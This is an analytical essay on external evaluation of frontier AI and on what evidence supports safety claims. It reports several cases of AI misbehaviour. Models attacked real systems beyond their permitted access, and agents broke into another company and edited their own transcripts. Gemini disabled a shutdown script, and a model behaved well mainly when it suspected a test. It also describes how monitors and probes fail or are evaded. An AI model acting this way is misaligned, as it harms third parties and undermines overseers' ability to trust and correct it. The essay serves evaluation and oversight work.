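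In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the details. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

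Outside assessors can find faults in an argument even when they accept its conclusion. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The case cited a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a later report. After reading a private version of that report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

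Other readers can't fully check this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A reader outside the company therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

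A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply with the same title, sent the same day, the committee's chair asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Byrne's argument seems right as far as commercial secrecy goes, since a reason for keeping information from competitors is not by itself a reason for keeping it from members of parliament who will not publish it. The members would probably still need experts to help them interpret the report.

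OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

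- training did not reward models for subverting safeguards
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

These assessments mostly concern training, behaviour and reasoning. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, but Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers. This fits Zednik's view that creators are the people who need to know how a system works. But if the other assessors rely on what models do and write, they may miss a model that suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it.

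Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It is reasonable to give a board committee more than the public, but the public will learn nothing from this pilot about unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release.

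OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics don't think the company's new safety programme provides it. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

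Von Arx's complaint is serious because employees can point out gaps that an assessor would seldom notice from the files alone. Readers who can't check the evidence can still learn where the assessors couldn't check it, because Apollo may publish how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. It can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

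### What the law requires developers to explain

European law gives different readers different rights to an explanation. In 2019, as Zednik noted, lawyers still disagreed about whether the EU's data protection law gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A complete low-level description therefore does not meet the legal requirement for this reader. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to disclose the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may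 see. Byrne is asking for something similar.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and evaluation, and to give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which would help if its own staff can't check an argument about circuits.

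The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, so the date this right takes effect may have changed.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers of general-purpose models one way to comply. Under its safety chapter, developers should send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report should include a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Together, these are close to a safety claim with its scope. The developer chooses the level of explanation that supports the justification. The public may see only a summary.

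OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both this code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may remove trade secrets from the published version, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets.

None of these laws requires a developer to explain a model neuron by neuron. A developer whose safety argument rests on the model's behaviour and on outside restrictions may never have to describe its internals in detail. But if a developer tells a regulator that a model is safe because a dangerous mechanism is absent, the regulator should ask for evidence at the level of mechanisms.

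### How a qualification gets lost

Regulators and committees rarely see a finding in its original form. In this hypothetical example, engineers study a feature of the repair assistant that responds to some signs of testing, and their result passes through two documents before anyone acts on it.

| Step | What it states | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' finding | In 400 short jobs, suppressing a feature that responds to some signs of testing led to no tampering | |
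| Technical report | In 400 jobs, suppressing the assistant's awareness of testing led to no tampering | The jobs were short, and the feature covers only some signs |
| Summary | The assistant behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test | The result comes from one intervention on 400 jobs |
| Decision | Customers can use the assistant without human review | Any limit on the length or kind of job |

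Each row is a new claim that can be false even if the row above it is true. For example, if the assistant tampers only in long jobs, the engineers' finding is correct but the decision is wrong. This can happen without anyone lying, if each writer leaves out a detail that seems unimportant or that the next reader might not understand.

Something similar happened in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, though the finding concerned the pace of research, not activations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated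 a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but it presented an estimate close to the threshold as a definite statement about which side the company was on. Anthropic could have kept the qualification by adding one clause saying that its best estimate was slightly below 2 and the true figure might be higher.

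White's letter gives Parliament less detail about METR's estimate than METR published. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On the benchmark behind this estimate, the rate rose by a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but by 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The letter keeps the words "likely" and "well-specified tasks", and mentions substantial uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, but gives no range for the acceleration itself. The committee can find the range in METR's published report, but a member who reads only the letter would probably think the figure more precise than it is.

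Developers can make such losses less likely by treating the scope and range as parts of the claim that anyone shortening it must keep. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify which claim the test setup was designed to examine. The repair assistant's technical report would then have to state that the engineers designed their experiment to test one feature in short jobs. The engineers should also read the final summary and be able to object to it in writing to the committee, because they are most likely to notice a missing condition.

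The committee can also build the condition into the product. If the evidence covers only jobs of up to 10,000 tokens, the software can send longer jobs to a human reviewer. The limit then still applies even if the people who approved the release forget the reason for it.

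## Which safety claims each level can support

A committee that limits the repair assistant to short jobs relies on a claim about how often the assistant fails in conditions that evaluators have tested. Other decisions depend on claims that a system lacks a dangerous ability, that it lacks a harmful disposition even in new conditions, or that an incident had a particular cause. Evidence that strongly supports one of these claims may barely support another.

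### A failure is rare in known conditions

Test results are enough to support a claim about how often the assistant tampers, if the tests resemble use. The assistant completed 300 short jobs honestly, so we can conclude that it tampers on at most about 1% of similar jobs without knowing why it behaved honestly. Records of real use are better evidence, if someone can search them reliably.

Anthropic made a search of this kind in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six with such unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. That search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026),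 published in September, describes a much wider search. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found the three incidents already disclosed, a fourth that staff had found in August, and no others of similar severity.

A count like this is only as reliable as the search that produced it. Finding all four known incidents rules out a detection rate below about 47% (0.47⁴ is about 0.05), but not a rate of 60%. Anthropic also knew about those incidents when it designed the search, so even the 47% lower bound may be too high.

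The rate also depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic later built a simulated test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. One of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. This is consistent with the figure of one in 23,500, which averages over several models and many kinds of test. Presumably few of those tests combined an open connection with such a task. The search was good evidence for deciding which incidents to disclose and whom to notify, which didn't require explaining the models' behaviour. It would have been poor evidence that the same models were safe to use in another badly configured test.

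### The system lacks a dangerous ability

An ability is something a system can do, so behaviour is the natural level to test it at. A single success refutes the claim that the ability is absent. To support the claim, evaluators have to try hard to bring out the ability, using better prompts, more tools and further training, and still get scores well below the danger threshold.

A low score is misleading if the model can do the task but doesn't. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. An evaluator who saw only the second score would probably conclude that the model didn't know the subject.

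The researchers traced the drop to the model's attention heads. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, so the heads that normally pick out the correct answer attended less to that answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. They present these results as preliminary.

In this experiment, deleting the harmful statement would have revealed the knowledge just as well. Internal methods are more useful when evaluators don't know why a model doesn't give an answer, as with the models that apparently still had hazardous knowledge but didn't show it. Even then, if evaluators fail to restore the ability, they may just have suppressed the wrong feature.

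Google DeepMind used behavioural tests to argue that a model was incapable of scheming, and the outside review's main objections were about those tests. So the conclusion did not depend on an explanation of the model's internals, although one could have helped show whether low scores reflected inability.

A well-supported claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability can justify releasing it without safeguards against that ability, but only until the system improves. New software around a model can give it an ability without changing its weights, so a developer needs a margin between the measured score and the dangerous level, and should repeat the tests after any major change.

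### The system lacks a harmful disposition

The repair assistant can edit files, so it is able to tamper. Its developer has to argue that it won't, even on jobs unlike any that evaluators have tried. Test results alone can't support this claim, so the developer also has to find what the good behaviour depends on and show that it will still be present when the assistant is in use. That usually means describing the assistant's beliefs, goals or algorithm, then using features or circuits to check the description.

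The clearest published attempt on a leading model is probably in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the experiment. The model never took the harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but in more than 80 of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion, including some that were simply the difference between its activations when told a scenario was fictional and when told it was real. They then pushed the activations away from those directions.

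When pushed along these directions, the model mentioned tests less often. With some of them it took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though most settings gave rates between 0 and 5%. Finding no harmful actions in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so chance could explain some of the smaller increases, but it would be hard for chance to explain 8%. Pushing along random directions had neither effect, so general disruption of the model is also an unlikely explanation.

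The model may have behaved well because it thought someone was watching, though Anthropic thought it more likely that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Either way, its good behaviour depended partly on something that might be absent in real use, and the tests alone had not shown this.

The internal evidence therefore changed what the test result meant, but it doesn't seem to have changed the decision, since Anthropic released the model. One reason for not being alarmed was that even the worst steered rate was no higher than the previous model's rate of about 11%. This comparison is fair only if the previous model wasn't also behaving better because it suspected it was being tested.

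If the steering had changed nothing, the evidence for a good disposition would have been only slightly stronger. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who expects that internal methods will be able to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". For now, evidence about disposition can help justify a limited release with monitoring and outside restrictions, but not the removal of those safeguards. A condition nobody varied or a mechanism nobody found would be enough to defeat the claim.

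### A given incident had a given cause

An incident investigator has to work out what would have happened if one factor had been different, which is difficult because the incident happened only once. The investigator doesn't have to predict behaviour in new conditions, because the incident has already happened.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the cybersecurity incidents within six weeks. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. The main evidence was that the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

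The new explanation came largely from resampling experiments. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs that it was on the real internet should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

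The evidence was also easier to interpret than the model's reasoning suggested. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to take each output as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that the model had been reckless in pursuing its task.

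Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, instead recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. A third model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. But when the researchers restarted it, it continued on most runs, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

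A simple calculation shows how much resampling can establish about a single event. Suppose the repair assistant tampers with a check, and an investigator restarts the job many times from just before that point. It tampers in 80% of these runs, and in 20% after someone removes an old date from a file name. The probability that the date was necessary for the original incident is then at least

(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75%

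If removing the date left the rate at 80%, this lower limit would be zero. But the probability that the date was necessary could still be as high as 25%, because the date might have caused tampering in some runs and prevented it in others. Both limits assume that the repeated runs resemble the original one.

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, but found only weak signs that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than it. The main conclusions do not depend on this evidence. Asking the models about their actions also helped little, partly because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

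The explanation affected some decisions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, lists changes made before the full assessment was ready. Isolating the tests from the internet, which Anthropic believes would have prevented the incidents, required no theory of the models. If the models had only been mistaken about where they were, better isolation and clearer instructions might have been enough. Anthropic concluded that they were also biased and reckless, so it added pre-release tests for those behaviours, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

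The inquiry did not find a single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. More alignment training reduced it on a separate test. An engineer can therefore know what would have stopped an attack without knowing why the model had the tendency.

Investigators can't run such experiments without the model. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and their report doesn't mention activations. The agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and had succeeded in altering parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. Causal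 claims based on such records are weaker than those based on experiments, even when investigators read the records carefully.

### The four claims compared

| Claim | Level that can suffice | Evidence needed | What would defeat it | Decision it can support | Role of internal evidence in the documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure is rare in known conditions | Test results or records of use | Enough cases from those conditions, and a reliable way to spot failures | Different conditions, or failures that the search misses | Release within those conditions, or whom to notify | None |
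| The system lacks a dangerous ability | Behaviour under strong efforts to bring the ability out | Scores well below the dangerous level, and reasons to think the model isn't withholding | One success, or new tools or training | Release without safeguards against that ability, until the system changes | None |
| The system lacks a harmful disposition | Beliefs, goals or algorithm, checked against features or circuits | Interventions on whatever may differ between tests and use | A condition nobody varied, or a mechanism nobody found | Limited release with other safeguards | Changed the meaning of the test result, but apparently not the release decision |
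| An incident had a given cause | Any level that includes a factor whose change would have prevented it | Repeated runs with that factor changed | Altered records, no access to the model, or a better rival explanation | Repairs, new tests and decisions about responsibility | Accompanied behavioural experiments, which led to new tests |

The internal evidence made the most difference to the claim about disposition, which is the hardest of the four to establish. Researchers who disagree about which level to work at often have different safety claims in mind.

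### Four positions on where to work

Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires understanding how a network works as a whole. They want researchers to study it as biologists study an organism, by dividing its behaviour into functions, finding the part that performs each one and testing how the parts work together. They accept that this takes more time and labour than explaining one output at a time, but say that explanations of single outputs, however many there are, don't show how the system will respond to new inputs.

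The best argument for mechanistic explanations is that nobody can test every input. Suppose an airport scanner had the same weakness as CLIP, the image model that mistook an apple for a phone because of a paper label. Its testers could not try every weapon with every label, but someone who understood how the scanner combined pictures and text could predict the failure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argues that developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out.

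The CLIP example supports a weaker conclusion than Kästner and Crook draw, because researchers predicted the errors after understanding one group of neurons, not the whole network. Understanding a whole network may also be impossible. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda, who helped found this field, no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If Kästner and Crook are right about what safety requires and Nanda is right about what is possible, nobody can currently show that an advanced model is safe in all conditions. This conclusion may be true, but it does little to help an evaluator choose what to study next.

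In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and changing those patterns to make models more honest or harder to attack. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and that psychologists seldom explain a decision neuron by neuron. As evidence, they cite the finding that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Researchers analysing a 70-billion-parameter model took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

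They also argue that nobody could compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases in which risks often arise. If a paragraph were enough, the model would not need to be so large. This argument is persuasive against a short explanation of everything a model does, but much less so against a short explanation of one property. For example, "The repair assistant ignores signs of testing" could be true even if no paragraph could explain how the assistant repairs software.

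More seriously, the compression argument applies equally to their own approach. A pattern labelled "honesty" also summarises many details, and may leave out the unusual case in which the model lies. Meteorologists can check their large-scale variables against the weather every day, but an evaluator may never have seen the situation in which such a pattern stops predicting behaviour. Their verdict that this research had produced almost no returns also dates from May 2025, before an audit helped trace Claude Opus 4.6's answers in the wrong language to faulty training data.

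Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants researchers to choose methods by their results. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends starting with a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how well they reconstructed activations, which did not show whether they were useful. It learned more from testing them on practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example of simple steering working better than complex methods.

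Another of the team's examples shows that an explanation can need very little internal detail. Researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

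Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents also came from reading a model's reasoning, and it was wrong. The Google DeepMind researchers had tested their explanation by changing the instruction and checking the result, as Anthropic later did with edited transcripts. Simple methods can therefore be enough, but only when someone tests the explanation they suggest.

The main weakness of this approach is that a task can guide research only if someone can score it. Researchers can score a lie detector on known lies, but they want to know whether it will catch lies that nobody has recognised. The team acknowledges this and warns that a detector responding only to open admissions could do very well on a test and miss real deception. It also accepts that research without a defined task may produce the largest breakthroughs, though it thinks too many researchers already prefer such work.

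Anthropic's team has also given up complete decomposition as its main aim and now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey adds that it is pursuing research that describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction. One reason for the change is that outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that developers now have real incidents to explain, and explaining them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

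This is a strong argument for having the methods ready, but the September assessment raises doubts about how well they work. It was the kind of investigation Lindsey has in mind, and the experiments with edited transcripts contributed far more to it than the activations did. Working at several levels also leaves open what to do when the levels conflict, for example when a description of a model's beliefs indicates honesty and a feature indicates deception. If researchers stop trying to account for the whole network, they will be less able to help a developer show that something is absent from it.

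### Disagreements about facts and about claims

Some of these disagreements are factual. Kästner and Crook think biological methods can reveal how a large network is organised, while Nanda and Hendrycks doubt that anyone can do so in enough detail. Researchers could make progress on that question by measuring how much of a network's behaviour, including rare behaviour, their explanations predict.

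Whether high-level patterns are enough is also a factual question, but it has no general answer. A pattern might pass the test for sufficient detail on ordinary conversations but fail it on attacks. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare networks to the weather, and their opponents point out that networks are made of neurons, but neither argument settles the question. Both sides have to vary the details beneath a pattern and see whether the hazardous behaviour changes.

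Researchers also disagree about how long evidence from outside the model will remain useful. Lindsey's case for internal monitoring becomes much stronger if models soon do most of their dangerous planning without writing it down. But if serious misbehaviour continues to require long written reasoning, simple methods will be enough in more cases.

Other disagreements are about which claims matter. Kästner and Crook want to know how a system will behave in untested situations. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly want to detect, explain and reduce problems. A method that misses many faults can still help with that, and Nanda expects internal methods to be worth having as one of several layers of defence. Kästner and Crook could accept this and still insist that such a method doesn't show that a model is safe.

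A developer that chooses its methods by the modest standard can't then rely on the ambitious claim in its safety case. If it looks for faults with methods it admits are incomplete, it can report the faults it found and fixed, but it needs other support for the claim that none remain. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six research orientations, and treat when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem. The answer probably differs between the four kinds of claim. Mechanistic understanding is usually unnecessary for a claim about a failure rate in known conditions. It matters most for a claim about a disposition in new conditions when no outside restriction limits the harm.

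### Combining evidence from two levels

A safety case will often use evidence from more than one level. This can make its conclusion more secure or less, depending on how the argument combines the evidence.

Some safety claims need evidence from both behavior and internals. The developer of a repair assistant might use tests to show that it rarely tampers when it suspects it is being tested, and experiments on its activations to show that this suspicion doesn't affect whether it tampers. Concluding that it rarely tampers on customers' jobs requires both premises. If the first has a 2% chance of being false and the second a 5% chance, the argument has up to a 7% chance of failing. More tests would reduce only the first figure.

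In other cases, either piece of evidence would be enough to reveal the problem. For example, an auditor might look for tampering in realistic test jobs and for a tampering mechanism inside the network. If each search misses a real problem 19% of the time, and their failures are independent, both will miss it 3.6% of the time (0.19²).

The failures may not be independent, because both searches can rely on the same assumption. Let q be the probability that a shared assumption is false, in which case both searches miss the problem. If the assumption is true, they miss it independently, with probabilities m₁ and m₂. Then

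chance that both miss = q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂

If q, m₁ and m₂ are all 10%, each search alone misses 19% of problems, and 10.9% get past both, about three times as many as the auditor would calculate by assuming independence. If the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a problem, two clean searches lower it to 1.2%, not the 0.4% that independence would imply. A third search that depends on the same assumption hardly helps, because the chance that all the searches miss a problem can never fall below q.

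Anthropic found an example of a shared assumption when it checked whether its monitors would have caught the cybersecurity incidents. One new kind of monitor reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It caught two of the three main incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor's verdict depended on the model's own account, so the two would not have been independent evidence that nothing was wrong.

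Evidence from different levels can still share a blind spot. Suppose engineers train a probe to detect when the repair assistant suspects a test, using jobs where the assistant mentioned a test as examples. The probe reads activations and an evaluator reads the chain of thought, but both may miss the kind of suspicion that the assistant never puts into words. A second probe trained on the same examples would probably have the same gap.

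The evidence on Sonnet 4.5 was better in this respect because it came from two methods with different weaknesses. The ordinary tests could mislead if the model recognised them as tests, and the steering experiment if the researchers had chosen the wrong directions. The steering experiment could therefore reveal a problem that the ordinary tests had missed. But both seem to have used the same scenarios, in which case neither could reveal a disposition that appears only under a different kind of temptation.

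Developers can also destroy independence after establishing it. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe went from detecting its target to missing it every time. This worked only when the researchers had access to the probe or control over training. A developer has both, and might do the same by accident if it trained the assistant until a probe for tampering stopped triggering.

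Planted faults can also show how often two methods miss the same faults. With 100 planted faults and the figures above, an auditor should expect both methods to miss about 11 if they share the assumption, and about four if their failures are independent. Because real faults may differ from planted ones, it also helps to include some evidence that doesn't depend on reading the model correctly, such as evidence that outside software reliably stops the repair assistant from changing the check files.
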